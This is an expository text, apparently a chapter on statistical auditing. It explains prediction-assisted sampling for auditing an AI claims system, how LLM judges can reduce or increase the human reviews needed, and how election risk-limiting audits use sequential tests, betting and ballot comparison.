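A tax agency that audits risky returns more often can weight its results to represent everyone, but the estimate still uses only the returns it audited. A model that predicts the results for the returns it didn't audit adds information. Those predictions may be wrong on average, so people check a random sample and use the results to correct the predictions. In *Active Statistical Inference*, Zrnic and Candès (2024) also use the model to help choose which items people check. In their experiments, this sometimes saved 80% or more of the reviews that a plain random sample would need. Savings that large require accurate uncertainty scores from the model, and a model with bad scores can do worse than no model.

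### Correcting the model's average

Suppose an AI model reads all one million monthly claims from the first section's example, where 5% of decisions are wrong. It flags 80% of the wrong decisions and 5% of the right ones. Of the 87,500 flagged claims, 46% were wrongly decided, compared with 1.1% of the 912,500 unflagged claims. An auditor who knows these percentages from earlier reviews can predict an error probability of 0.46 for each flagged claim and 0.011 for each unflagged one.

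Those predictions go out of date when the system changes, so people still check a sample. Let fᵢ be the prediction for claim i, yᵢ the reviewer's verdict (1 for a wrong decision, 0 for a right one) and πᵢ the inclusion probability. Cᵢ is 1 if people check the claim and 0 if they don't. The estimated error rate is

p̂ = (1/N) Σ [fᵢ + (yᵢ − fᵢ)Cᵢ/πᵢ].

The first part averages the predictions over all N claims. The second part corrects that average by applying the previous section's Horvitz–Thompson weighting to the model's errors instead of the verdicts. If an unflagged claim has a 1-in-500 chance of selection, finding it wrong adds about 495 errors to the estimated total, and finding it right subtracts about 5.

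Since Cᵢ/πᵢ averages 1, the predictions cancel out on average and leave yᵢ. The estimate is therefore unbiased however bad the model is, as long as every claim has a known, nonzero chance of selection and the model was not trained on the verdict it predicts. An auditor who trains the model on the same reviews can split the reviews into parts and predict the verdicts in each part with a model trained on the other parts.

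Koomullil (2026), in *Counting Under Disagreement*, estimated how much of $126.4 billion in private grants to US universities was for research, using 121,070 different descriptions of purpose from tax returns. A rule-based program and three language models classified every description, and people read a sample of 651. Eight ways of predicting the human reading gave totals between $12.5 billion and $15.0 billion. The correction brought all eight totals within $0.4 billion of each other.

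The variance of the estimate is

Var(p̂) = (1/N) {Var(y) + E[(y − f)²(1/π − 1)]}.

The first term is the noise that would remain even if people checked every claim, because this month's claims are a sample of what the system might face. It drops out if the question is only about this month. The second term is the noise added by leaving claims unchecked. A claim adds nothing to this term if its prediction is exactly right or if people are certain to check it. Otherwise, it adds the squared error of the prediction times roughly one over the inclusion probability, so claims with large prediction errors and a low chance of being checked add the most.

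With uniform sampling, this is an older method called prediction-powered inference, and the variance is approximately the model's mean squared error divided by the number of reviews. In the claims example, the mean squared error is 0.0316, while the variance of the verdicts is 0.0475, so 2,000 reviews give an estimate as precise as about 3,000 would without the model. This gain depends on converting the model's flags into probabilities. If the auditor used the raw flags (1 or 0) as predictions, the mean squared error would be 0.0575, and 2,000 reviews would be only as precise as about 1,650 without the model.

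### Expected error is not the same as risk or stakes

For a fixed number of reviews, the variance is lowest when each item's inclusion probability is proportional to the typical size of the model's error on it, √E[(y − f)²]. This is Neyman's rule from the previous section, applied to single items instead of groups. If the model gives an accurate probability p that a decision is wrong, the typical size of its error on that decision is √(p(1 − p)), which is largest when p is 50%.

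A claim that is 99% likely to be wrong therefore gets no more reviews than one that is 1% likely to be wrong, because a reviewer would learn little from either. A claim that is 50% likely to be wrong gets five times as many. Someone who wants to recover money should start with the 99% claim.

For estimates of money or harm, the best inclusion probability is proportional to the amount at stake times the expected error. In Koomullil's data, the single word "Education" describes 45,082 grants worth $13.9 billion. A sample drawn in proportion to dollars would almost certainly include this description, but all the human and machine readers agreed that it does not mean research, so another reading would hardly reduce the uncertainty.

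Koomullil used his human sample to simulate audits of 100 readings each. Choosing descriptions by dollars times predicted error made the typical error in the estimated total 42% smaller than choosing by dollars alone. Achieving the same reduction by adding readings would take about three times as many. That result used the answers his three readers settled on after discussion. With one reader or the majority as the reference, the reduction was between 9% and 36%, and it nearly vanished when he restricted the prediction model most heavily.

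For yes-or-no verdicts, Zrnic and Candès use a simpler uncertainty score, twice the smaller of p and 1 − p. When errors are rare, this score is too steep. Between p = 50% and p = 1%, the expected error falls by a factor of 5 and the score by a factor of 50. The difference matters a lot in the claims example:

| How the auditor spends 2,000 reviews | Flagged claims | Unflagged claims | Effective sample size |
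|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, without predictions | 175 | 1,825 | 2,000 |
| Uniform, with predictions | 175 | 1,825 | 3,010 |
| In proportion to expected error | 630 | 1,370 | 4,950 |
| In proportion to the uncertainty score | 1,600 | 400 | 2,000 |

Sampling claims in proportion to their scores removes the whole benefit of using the model, even though the model's probabilities are exactly right. The same happens whenever the probabilities are accurate and all below 50%. For a claim with predicted probability p, the squared error averages p(1 − p). Dividing this by an inclusion probability proportional to p leaves a variance that doesn't depend on how well the model separates good claims from bad ones.

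### What overconfidence does to the estimate

The problem is worse when the model's probabilities are inaccurate. Suppose that 10,000 of the million claims arrive on a new form and 20% of the decisions on them are wrong, but the model gives each decision a near-zero probability of error. Because the auditor samples by expected error, each of these claims has only a 1-in-10,000 chance of selection.

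People check an average of one claim on the new form each month. In 82% of months, they find no error on it, and the estimate misses nearly all of the form's 2,000 errors. In most other months, they find one, which adds 10,000 to the estimated number of errors, or one percentage point to the estimated error rate. The estimate is still right on average, but the new form alone gives it a standard error of 0.45 points, while all the other claims contribute 0.31. The new form therefore accounts for two-thirds of the variance, although it has only 1% of the claims. The combined standard error is 0.54 points, compared with 0.49 for a uniform sample of the same size without any model.

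A minimum inclusion probability of 1 in 1,000 would fix most of this and add nine reviews a month. The new form's contribution would fall to 0.14 points, and the combined standard error to 0.34. Ordinary unflagged claims would be unaffected, because they already have a 1-in-670 chance of being selected.

In months when the audit finds nothing, the auditor also can't tell that the margin of error is too small. In Koomullil's simulations, confidence intervals missed the true total too often when some inclusion probabilities were close to zero. When the model was poorly calibrated, choosing items by dollar value times predicted error did worse than choosing by dollar value alone. Setting a minimum inclusion probability reduced both problems but did not eliminate the loss from poor calibration.

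### Mixing the model's choices with uniform sampling

In *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025) produced this kind of failure with real survey data. They used a Pew Research Center survey conducted after the 2020 US presidential election to estimate the share of people who approved of Joe Biden's political messaging. A neural network predicted each person's answer from demographic information, and active sampling favoured people whose predicted answers were more uncertain. They trained the network on a small dataset to make its uncertainty scores poor.

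Over 500 repetitions, active sampling had a smaller effective sample size than uniform sampling with the same predictions, and its results varied much more. Its 90% confidence intervals still contained the true share about 90% of the time, so the method had become inefficient but not biased.

Their remedy is to move the inclusion probabilities part of the way towards the uniform rate, n/N, without changing the expected number of reviews. If λ is the weight on uniform sampling, a linear mix is

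π(λ) = (1 − λ)π + λn/N,

and a geometric mix is

π(λ) ∝ π^(1−λ) × (n/N)^λ.

At λ = 0, the model's predictions determine which items people check, and at λ = 1, people check a uniform sample. A linear mix of the two guarantees every item at least λ times the uniform rate, while a geometric mix guarantees no such minimum. For claims on the new form, an equal linear mix gives an inclusion probability of about 1 in 950, and an equal geometric mix gives about 1 in 2,200 before rescaling.

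Of the three kinds of mix that Li and colleagues tried on the Pew data, the geometric mix still had the largest effective sample size, and they recommend it as the default. One possible reason is that a weight of one half takes the square root of the uncertainty score, which removes nearly all of its excess steepness. In the claims example, this raises the effective sample size from 2,000 to about 4,850. A linear mix can reach the maximum of 4,950, but it needs a 68% weight on uniform sampling.

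To choose λ, people first review a small starting sample, which counts towards the budget. The auditor uses it to estimate the model's squared error on each item, ê², then tries a range of values for λ and keeps the one with the lowest average of ê²/π(λ). This doesn't work if the original inclusion probabilities are proportional to ê, because the same error estimates are then used both to set the probabilities and to evaluate them, and the result is always λ = 0.

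Li and colleagues therefore allow for mistakes in ê². They choose the λ that minimises the worst-case average of

(ê² + ε)/π(λ),

where the errors ε can take any values whose combined size (the square root of the sum of their squares) is at most c. The worst case puts the most extra error on the items with the lowest inclusion probabilities, so a larger c pushes the choice towards uniform sampling. They set c by cross-validation, which means testing different values on parts of the data held back from fitting.

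Li and colleagues prove that the variance will be no higher than with either pure rule if the chosen λ approaches the best one as the data grow. It does so if the error estimates converge to the true errors, there is a single best λ, and inclusion probabilities stay above some positive minimum. The guarantee is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests, because it concerns large samples and assumes accurate error estimates, which an overconfident model lacks. The worst-case version is designed for inaccurate estimates, but the support for it is experimental, and they acknowledge that a poor choice of c can lead to too much or too little mixing.

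The experiments used the Pew survey, Californian census data on age and income, and three text-labelling tasks on political leaning, politeness and misinformation. The robust method's effective sample size matched or exceeded that of both pure rules almost everywhere. In the text tasks, active sampling relied on the confidence scores that the language model GPT-4o gave for its answers. These were often too high, which led to tiny inclusion probabilities and wide intervals.

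In a synthetic example, the estimated error was half its true size in one region and a quarter too high in the rest. With 1,400 of 7,000 items reviewed, the effective sample size was 1,213 for active sampling, 1,400 for uniform sampling and 1,491 for the robust mix. The robust mix increased the effective sample size by only 6.5% over uniform sampling, so its main benefit here was avoiding the 13% loss from active sampling.

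### Learning the sampling rule from the data

*Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (Ma and Candès, 2026) presents a method that uses a smooth curve to convert each item's uncertainty score into an inclusion probability. OPAL chooses the curve that gives the lowest estimated variance for the budget, rather than fixing it in advance. Because the curve is smooth, items with similar scores get similar probabilities, which reduces the effect of errors in individual scores.

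When each rule was mixed with uniform sampling in simulations, the best mix for sampling in proportion to uncertainty often had a large uniform share, while the best mix for OPAL usually had little or none. Part of the difference may come from the shape of the rule rather than from overconfidence. In the claims example, the uncertainty score needs a 68% uniform share even with perfectly accurate probabilities, whereas OPAL could learn the right curve directly.

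Ma and Candès also tested OPAL on 19,596 chest X-rays, to compare how often patients under and over 40 had an enlarged heart. Its effective sample size was nearly three times the number of X-rays that experts labelled. In a test on 932 breast cancer samples, the classifier missed many cases of the subtype being studied. Uncertainty sampling gained almost nothing over expert labels alone, but OPAL still did better.

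The threefold gain isn't comparable with the 6.5% in Li and colleagues' example because Ma and Candès compare against expert labels without any predictions, while Li and colleagues compare against uniform sampling that already uses predictions. The OPAL experiments mix uncertainty sampling with a fixed share of uniform sampling, one half by default, so they don't show whether OPAL beats a mix with a well-chosen λ.

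OPAL still needs a floor. Its proofs assume that inclusion probabilities stay above a positive minimum. Its curve also depends only on the uncertainty score, so if faulty claims on a new form get the same low score as ordinary correct claims, OPAL will check them just as rarely. In a test on protein structures, the intervals from both OPAL and uncertainty sampling sometimes missed the true value more often than they should with fewer than 500 labels.

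### How many human reviews an AI judge can save

Many developers now have one language model judge another's outputs and use people only to confirm that the judge usually agrees with them. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, instead keeps the human reviews in the estimate and calculates how many it needs. Let n* be the number of reviews needed without a judge, N the number of items the judge rates, and R² the share of the variance in human verdicts that the judge's ratings explain. With uniform sampling, Kim's variance equation gives

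n = n*(1 − R²)/(1 − R²n*/N).

If 200 human reviews would be enough without a judge and R² is 0.7, an audit with 2,000 judge ratings needs 65 human reviews. Additional ratings help less and less, because the number of human reviews can't fall below (1 − R²) times the number needed without a judge, which is 60 here. If R² is zero, the judge doesn't reduce the number of human reviews needed.

For rare errors, R² can be low even when the judge is usually right. In the claims example, a judge that approved every claim would be right 95% of the time but have an R² of zero. The AI model is right about 94% of claims and has an R² of 0.33, so using its predictions would reduce the number of reviews needed to detect a one-point rise in the error rate from 3,118 to about 2,080.

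Kim also looks at judges that are reliable on some kinds of item and unreliable on others. In her example, two groups of 500 items have R² values of 0.8 and 0.3, and the audit has to be as precise as 200 human reviews. The smallest sample that achieves this has 94 reviews, 33 from the reliable group and 61 from the other. Sampling both groups at the same rate would take about 101. A badly chosen split takes 195, with 150 from the reliable group and 45 from the other.

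A bad split of reviews can thus lose much more precision than a perfect one gains. Across the designs Kim compared, dividing reviews optimally saved at most 12.9% compared with a single rate. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, found a similar pattern when they grouped 8,000 answers from the model GPT-5.5 by its stated confidence and simulated audits of 200 answers. Reviewing each group in proportion to its size gave a typical error of 2.46 percentage points, and the best possible split gave 2.41. Reviewing equal numbers from every group gave 4.56, because many reviews went to confidence levels that the model rarely stated. A uniform sample of 75 answers would be about as precise.

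An auditor has to estimate R² from a pilot study, and if the pilot overestimates it, the auditor will plan too few reviews. If the true R² in Kim's first example were 0.4 instead of 0.7, the 65 reviews would be equivalent to about 106, not 200. She advises planning with a cautiously low value.

The method also treats human verdicts as the truth. Koomullil's three readers agreed on whether a description was research in only 77% of cases, and his estimated total changed by $3.93 billion depending on whose reading he used. That was 2.7 times the sampling interval, so a more precise estimate based on one reader would not have resolved the question.

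### Why a judge can increase the number of reviews

Choi and colleagues report that using language models as judges reduces the number of human labels needed by much less than Kim's formula suggests. They had eight language models answer multiple-choice questions and judge each other's answers, which makes 56 pairs of judge and judged model. Only six pairs needed fewer human labels than a direct random check of the same precision on the text benchmark MMLU-Pro, and none did on MMMU-Pro, which includes images.

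They use human labels only to estimate how often the judge accepts correct answers, s, and wrong ones, a. If it accepts a share q of all answers, the judged model's accuracy is

(q − a)/(s − a).

When s and a are close, the division magnifies any error in the estimates. More judge ratings make q more precise, but not s or a. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but accepting every answer would have been right 80.5% of the time. Using this judge with this model required four times as many human labels as a direct check.

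The two studies are consistent because they use the human labels differently. Kim's estimate measures accuracy directly from the labels and relies on the judge's ratings only as far as they predict those labels. With the AI model from the claims example, the method of Choi and colleagues would take 1.9 times as many human reviews as using no judge, while Kim's would take a third fewer. On MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.5 accepted 84% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones, and at those rates Kim's method would still need about a fifth fewer reviews. Choi and colleagues' results are therefore better evidence against their way of using a judge than against judges in general. However, Choi and colleagues point out that with very few labels, estimating how much weight to give the judge can add a lot of noise.

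Judge ratings also cost money. For the six favourable pairs, the judge paid off only if a human label cost more than a break-even price, which ranged from $0.09 to $21.55 across the pairs.

### Errors that the judge shares with the system

A judge is least useful when it makes the same mistakes as the system it judges. In Koomullil's sample, all three language models differed from the human answer on 3.8% of descriptions, compared with the 0.2% expected if their errors had been independent. Agreement between models is therefore much weaker evidence that an answer is correct than it appears. An auditor who sent people only the descriptions on which the models disagreed would never find the ones they all got wrong in the same way.

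Suppose the error rate in the claims system rises from 5% to 6%, and the AI model flags none of the new errors. The share of flagged claims stays at 8.75%, so the flags alone show nothing, however many claims the model reads. People can still detect the rise, but the number of reviews depends on how the auditor divides them:

| How the auditor chooses claims | Share of reviews on unflagged claims | Reviews to detect the rise |
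|---|---|---|
| Uniform, without predictions | 91% | 3,118 |
| Uniform, with predictions | 91% | 2,150 |
| In proportion to expected error | 69% | 1,440 |
| In proportion to the uncertainty score | 20% | 3,770 |
| Nearly all reviews on flagged claims | 1% | 72,500 |

The model still reduces the number of reviews needed in the second and third rows because it predicts many of the old errors, which would otherwise add noise. Sampling by expected error works best, even though the model doesn't detect the new errors, because it leaves more than two-thirds of the reviews for unflagged claims.

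In the last row, about 725 reviews of unflagged claims provide nearly all the evidence. Unflagged claims therefore need a minimum share of reviews, like the low-stakes decisions in the previous section. An operator should keep that minimum even when the judge's record looks good, because a good record on old errors is weak evidence that the judge will catch new ones. The judge's behaviour can also drift over time, which a later section covers.

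## Election audits: stopping as soon as the evidence is strong enough

In the audits described so far, the auditor collects a sample of a planned size and then tests it. Election officials who did this would often count more ballots than they need, because a few hundred can confirm a landslide. In a risk-limiting audit, they draw paper ballots at random until the evidence for the reported winner is strong enough, and they count every ballot by hand if it never is. Stopping early saves a third or more of the work on average, but the sample still grows with the inverse square of the margin. Officials save far more when they can compare each sampled ballot with the machine's record of it.

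### A limit on confirming the wrong winner

*A Gentle Introduction to Risk-Limiting Audits* (Lindeman and Stark, 2012) defines the risk limit as the largest chance that an audit stops short of a full hand count when the reported outcome is wrong, whether because of a software bug, a badly configured scanner or fraud. With a 10% risk limit, an audit has at least a 90% chance of correcting a wrong outcome. The 10% applies only when the reported outcome is wrong, so it doesn't mean that one audited result in ten is wrong. Most reported outcomes are right, and an audit can't make them wrong, because only a full hand count can replace the reported result.

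Election officials treat the reported result as wrong until the sample shows that it is right, whereas the auditor in the first section's claims audit assumed that the system was healthy until the sample showed a rise in errors. In a close race, a small sample therefore leads to more counting instead of false reassurance.

An operator could audit the claims system in the same way, allowing at most a 5% chance of passing a system with an error rate of 6% or more. A healthy system with a 5% error rate would then need about 3,200 checks on average to pass. If an audit found nothing unusual in 500 claims, it would still have to continue before the system could pass.

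The guarantee also requires that voters had a chance to check their paper ballots, and that officials can show nobody has added, removed or altered ballots since. Lindeman and Stark warn that without that evidence, the audit may be only for show.

### Why repeated looks break an ordinary test

Running an ordinary test after each batch of items and stopping at the first significant result is the simplest way to stop early, but it raises the chance of a false alarm. Suppose an auditor tests a healthy claims system after every 300 claims, using all the results so far and a 5% false-alarm rate for each test. The chance of at least one false alarm is about 13% over the first five tests and about 17% over the first ten.

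The total chance of a false alarm rises more slowly than it would for independent tests, because each test reuses the earlier data. But it still rises with every look, and if the auditor never stops looking, a false alarm becomes certain. An election official who kept drawing ballots until an ordinary test favoured the reported winner would too often confirm a candidate who had actually lost. A later section gives false-alarm rates that researchers measured when they tested AI systems repeatedly.

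### Wald's sequential test

Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, solved this problem with the sequential probability ratio test, which lets the auditor check the evidence after every item. The auditor starts the likelihood ratio from the first section at 1 and updates it after each decision. For error rates of 6% and 5%, each wrong decision multiplies the ratio by 0.06/0.05 = 1.2, and each right one multiplies it by 0.94/0.95, or about 0.989, so about 17 right decisions cancel out one wrong one.

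The auditor stops when the ratio rises to an upper boundary A, which triggers the alarm, or falls to a lower boundary B, which clears the system. To find A, consider all the sequences of results that end there. Each is about A times as probable at a 6% error rate as at 5%. The alarm should go off 80% of the time at 6% and 5% of the time at 5%, so 0.80 = A × 0.05 and A = 16. Likewise, the test should clear the system 20% of the time at 6% and 95% of the time at 5%, so B = 0.20/0.95, or about 0.21. In general,

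A = (1 − β)/α and B = β/(1 − α).

In practice, the auditor only has to count errors. After checking n claims, the auditor raises an alarm if there are at least 14.4 + 0.0549n errors, passes the system if there are at most 0.0549n − 8.1, and otherwise keeps checking. At 1,000 claims, that means an alarm at 70 or more errors and a pass at 46 or fewer.

The expected sample size is the average evidence at the end of the test divided by the average evidence per claim. The logarithms of the boundaries are 2.77 and −1.56. If the true error rate is 6%, the test ends at the upper boundary 80% of the time, so the average evidence at the end is 0.8 × 2.77 − 0.2 × 1.56 = 1.91. The average evidence per claim is the relative entropy D from the first section, here 0.00099. Dividing gives about 1,920 claims, compared with 3,118 for a fixed sample.

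| Rise from 5% | Fixed sample | Sequential test, rise is real | Sequential test, no rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 3,118 | 1,920 | 1,430 |
| 0.5 points | 12,116 | 7,470 | 5,420 |
| 0.1 points | 295,547 | 182,000 | 129,000 |

The sequential figures are averages, and they are slightly too low because the ratio usually ends a little past the boundary. The test reduces the number of checks by about 38% when the rise is real and by more than half when there is none. The number of checks is still inversely proportional to δ², because the boundaries depend only on α and β, while the evidence per claim is proportional to δ².

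The Neyman–Pearson lemma shows that no test is better than counting errors when the sample size is fixed. Wald and Wolfowitz proved the corresponding result for sequential tests in 1948. Of all tests with the same false-positive and false-negative rates, Wald's needs the fewest observations on average, both when the true error rate is 5% and when it is 6%.

A single run can still need more claims than the fixed sample of 3,118. By a bell-curve approximation, about one run in seven does when the error rate is 6%, and about one in ten when it is 5%. An auditor has to either plan for more claims than the average run needs or set a maximum and accept some loss of power.

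The auditor also has to choose the 6% in advance, and the test works less well if the true rate differs. If the true rate is 8%, the test takes about 570 checks to raise the alarm, compared with about 340 for a test designed for 8%. If the true rate is 5.3%, the test usually clears the system, raising the alarm only about one time in five.

### Drawing ballots until the winner is clear

Lindeman and Stark use Wald's test for ballot polling, in which people look only at the votes on randomly drawn ballots. Let s be the winner's reported share of the valid votes and t a small allowance, such as one percentage point. The test compares a tie with a winner's share of s − t:

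1. Set T to 1.
2. Draw a ballot at random, and ignore it if it has no valid vote.
3. If the vote is for the reported winner, multiply T by 2(s − t).
4. If it is for anyone else, multiply T by 2(1 − (s − t)).
5. Confirm the result if T exceeds 9.9, count all the ballots by hand if T falls below 0.011, and otherwise draw again.

The two boundaries follow from Wald's formulas with a 10% risk limit and a 1% chance of a needless hand count. If the winner reportedly got 60% of the vote and t is one point, each vote for the winner multiplies T by 1.18, and 14 in a row would be enough to stop the audit.

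In a two-candidate race, this takes an average of 120 ballots if the winner's true share is 60% (a 20-point margin), 480 if it is 55% (10 points) and 3,860 if it is 52% (4 points). *DiffSum* (2015), which proposes an even simpler polling audit, estimates the average without the allowance t as 2 ln(1/α)/m², where m is the margin. For a 4-point margin and a 10% risk limit, this gives about 2,900 ballots. The allowance therefore adds about a third to the number of ballots in a close race, but it reduces needless hand counts when the winner's lead is a little smaller than reported.

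The number of ballots cast hardly affects how many an audit needs to check. Californians cast 13.7 million ballots in the 2008 presidential election, and Barack Obama reportedly got 61.1% of the vote. Lindeman and Stark calculate that a ballot-polling audit could have confirmed his win there by checking about 97 ballots.

In practice, officials draw ballots in large rounds, because fetching them one at a time from storage across a state is slow. *The ATHENA Class of Risk-Limiting Ballot Polling Audits* (2020) calculates how large the first round must be to have a 90% chance of ending the audit, using margins from the 2016 presidential election. BRAVO, a standard polling audit based on Wald's test, would need 1,520 draws in Iowa (a margin of 10.1%), 10,732 in Arizona (3.8%) and 96,608 in Florida (1.2%). ATHENA would need 753, 5,204 and 46,563 in the same states.

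ATHENA needs about half as many ballots as BRAVO because BRAVO's stopping boundary is strict enough to allow a check after every ballot. Officials who check only at the end of each round don't need a boundary that strict, so ATHENA sets its boundary for the rounds they use.

### Testing by betting

Wald's test requires a specific alternative to the tie, usually based on the reported result. *RiLACS* (Waudby-Smith, Stark and Ramdas, 2021) describes audits that can work without one, in which the test is a series of bets against the claim that the reported winner did not win.

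Suppose Alice has reportedly beaten Bob. Count a vote for Alice as 1, a vote for Bob as 0 and an invalid ballot as ½. Alice won if the average over all ballots is above ½. An imaginary gambler starts with $1 and bets on each ballot before seeing it. To test a possible average μ, multiply the gambler's money after each ballot by

1 + λ(X − C).

X is the value of the ballot, and C is what the remaining ballots would average if the overall average were μ. C changes slightly with each draw. The gambler chooses a bet λ between 0 and 1/C, using only the ballots already drawn. With μ = ½, C starts at ½, so a bet of λ = 0.2 on the first draw multiplies the money by 1.1 for an Alice vote and by 0.9 for a Bob vote.

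If the race was a tie, every bet is fair and the gambler's expected money stays at $1. This is true even if the gambler stops playing on reaching $20. The expected money must also be at least $20 times the chance of reaching $20, so that chance is at most 5%. If Alice lost, the bets are worse than fair and the chance is smaller still. This result, Ville's inequality, holds however often auditors check the gambler's money and whatever strategy the gambler uses. An audit with a risk limit of α can therefore confirm the winner once the gambler has $1/α.

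Wald's likelihood ratio is a special case. In the claims example, multiplying by 1.2 after an error and by 0.989 after a right decision is the same as betting λ = 0.21 against a 5% error rate. A bad choice of λ slows the audit but never raises the risk.

Waudby-Smith and colleagues compare two main ways to choose λ. The first divides the difference between the candidates' reported votes by their sum and sets λ to twice the result, so a 55–45 split gives 0.2. In simulated elections with about a 10-point margin and no invalid ballots, this method and BRAVO finished fastest. With many invalid ballots, this method was much faster than BRAVO. It could slow down considerably when the reported totals contained large errors, even if the reported winner was correct.

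The second method, SqKelly, ignores the reported totals. It divides the $1 among many bet sizes, puts more on those suited to close races and adds up the results. Each part is a fair game in a tied race, so the combined bet is too. If the auditor splits the money equally among ten bet sizes, the best of them has to grow by a factor of 200, from 10 cents to $20, instead of by a factor of 20. Since money grows exponentially, that takes at most about 77% longer than putting everything on the best bet from the start.

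### Confidence sequences

The gambler can play a separate game against every possible value of μ. The bets rule out a value once the money in its game reaches 1/α. At any moment, the remaining values form an interval, and the intervals produced as more ballots come in make up a confidence sequence.

An ordinary 95% confidence interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value at one sample size chosen in advance. With a confidence sequence, there is a 95% chance that every interval in the series contains it. An official can therefore check the interval after each ballot and confirm Alice's win as soon as its lower end passes ½. Officials can also keep sampling for extra assurance, or give up and count every ballot by hand, without raising the risk of confirming a wrong result.

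To illustrate this, Waudby-Smith and colleagues simulated audits of Canada's 2019 federal election from the official hand-counted totals. In Waterloo, Ontario, the Liberals won 31,085 of 63,708 votes. The SqKelly audit confirmed their win after about 160 ballots, when the lower ends of six confidence sequences, one for each opponent, had all passed ½. Making six comparisons doesn't require a stricter limit for each. If the Liberals had lost, at least one opponent would have finished ahead of them, and the audit could confirm their win only by wrongly concluding that they had beaten that opponent.

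For the claims system, a confidence sequence would show how far the error rate might be from 5%, instead of only testing 5% against 6%, and would eventually detect even a rise to 5.3%.

### Comparing each ballot with its machine record

Many vote-counting machines now save a record of how they read each ballot. In a ballot-level comparison audit, auditors draw some of these records at random, find the matching paper ballots and check whether the machine read them correctly.

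Suppose the reported margin, as a share of all ballots, is m. If the reported winner actually lost or tied, the machine records must overstate the lead by at least m votes per ballot on average. Misreading one ballot can overstate the lead by at most two votes, which happens when the machine gives the winner a vote that belongs to the loser. The machine must therefore have misread at least m/2 of all ballots. By the same reasoning as the 3/p rule in the first section, the chance that n random ballots include none of the misread ones is at most (1 − m/2)ⁿ. Setting this bound to 10% gives n ≈ 4.6/m.

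Under Lindeman and Stark's rule for a 10% risk limit, an audit can stop after 4.8/m ballots if it has found no discrepancy, where m is the winner's lead divided by the number of ballots cast. In their example, 10,000 people vote and the reported winner leads by 4,000 to 3,500, so m is 5% and 96 matching ballots are enough. If the machine recorded one vote for the winner that belongs to the loser, the audit must check another 140 ballots. A smaller mistake in the winner's favour, such as missing a vote for the loser, adds 28.

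Fuller, Harrison and Russell (2026), in *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests*, give a formula for polling samples and simulate comparison audits. For a 5% risk limit and a 90% chance of finishing in one round, the sample sizes are:

| Margin | Ballot polling | Ballot-level comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 880 | 65 |
| 5% | 3,500 | 157 |
| 3% | 9,800 | 263 |
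| 2% | 22,000 | 395 |
| 1% | 89,000 | 1,020 |
| 0.5% | 354,000 | 2,537 |

Comparison audits need fewer ballots than polling audits because they remove most of the noise. In a polling audit of a close race, nearly every ballot counts as +1 or −1, depending on which side it favors, so the variance is about 1 per ballot and an average lead of 0.01 is hard to detect. A comparison audit subtracts the machine's reading of each ballot, which leaves zero for almost all of them. In the simulations, the machine overstated the lead by one vote on 0.1% of ballots and understated it by one vote on another 0.1%, and two-vote errors were a tenth as common. The variance is then 0.0028, about 1/360 of the variance in polling.

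These ordinary misreadings also make the comparison sample grow faster than the inverse of the margin, though more slowly than the inverse square. When the margin falls from 10% to 1%, the comparison sample grows sixteenfold instead of tenfold, while the polling sample grows a hundredfold. If the machines misread no ballots, a comparison audit would need a sample of only about 620 at a 1% margin.

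### When AI decisions can be compared in this way

An AI system that logs every decision already produces something like the machine's record. Suppose the claims system approves 61% of claims when 60% would be right. The equivalent of ballot polling would be to have people decide a random sample of claims themselves and compare their approval rate with the system's, which the log shows exactly. The equivalent of ballot-level comparison is to check each sampled decision against the reviewer's verdict. How much this helps depends on how often the two normally differ. If the differences normally cancel out, a one-sided test with a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power needs approximately:

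| What the auditor compares | Claims to review |
|---|---|
| Overall approval rates | 14,800 |
| Each decision, with 15% normally differing | 9,500 |
| Each decision, with 5% normally differing | 3,100 |
| Each decision, with none normally differing | 300 |

The sample sizes in the last row give a 95% chance of finding at least one wrong approval, and that is the only row where the sample size is inversely proportional to the bias. The 15% row is realistic for questions of judgement. Koomullil's three readers all agreed on 77% of grant descriptions, so any two of them differed on about 15% on average. At that level of disagreement, comparison saves only about a third of the work.

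Lindeman and Stark assume that every ballot has a correct reading, under rules that officials set before the audit starts. Some AI tasks come close to this, such as copying an amount from a form, applying a fixed price list or checking that a clinic exists. It is much less clear whether a treatment was necessary or an answer was helpful. Detailed written rules can reduce disagreement between reviewers, but they can also lead every reviewer to make the same error, and then the comparison would miss the bias.

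The record must also be final before anyone draws the sample. *Public Evidence from Secret Ballots* (2017) notes that the voting system has to commit to its reading of each ballot and link that reading to the paper ballot. For an AI system, that means storing the decisions where the operator can't change them. Otherwise, someone could correct only the sampled decisions.

### Georgia's 2024 audit

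Georgia audited its 2024 presidential result by counting randomly chosen batches of ballots by hand and comparing the batch totals with the machine's. The margin was 2.2%, and auditors examined 753,651 ballots, or about 15% of the 5 million cast. Fuller and colleagues estimate that this would take 5,234 hours at 25 seconds a ballot, not counting preparation. By their formula, ballot polling at that margin would need about 18,000 ballots, and ballot-level comparison would need fewer than 400.

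Batch audits take so much work because each batch provides only one comparison, however many ballots it contains. Lindeman and Stark say that 100 randomly chosen ballots can be almost as informative as 100 entire precincts. Fuller and colleagues think batch comparison works best in small elections that are likely to need a full recount anyway, since the audit will already have done most of the counting.

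Officials still use batches because finding a particular ballot can be difficult. When voters feed their own ballots into a machine, the ballots drop into a bin in no fixed order, which protects the secrecy of the vote. Some machines print an identifier on each ballot, but the identifiers are in random order too. To find the ballot that matches one record, someone has to read through half a batch on average.

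### Drawing the paper first

Fuller and colleagues propose a method called direct ballot selection. People draw a random ballot from the pile, read its identifier and look up the machine's record, rather than starting with a record and searching for the matching ballot.

This creates a new way to cheat. If many ballots for the loser carry the same identifier, they all lead to the same correct record. Someone can then fill the unused records with invented votes for the winner, and an auditor who starts from a ballot will never reach them. The audit therefore also checks the sample for repeated identifiers. As with shared birthdays in a group, the number of pairs that could match grows with the square of the sample size, so the sample needed to find a repeat grows only with the square root of N/m, where N is the number of ballots cast.

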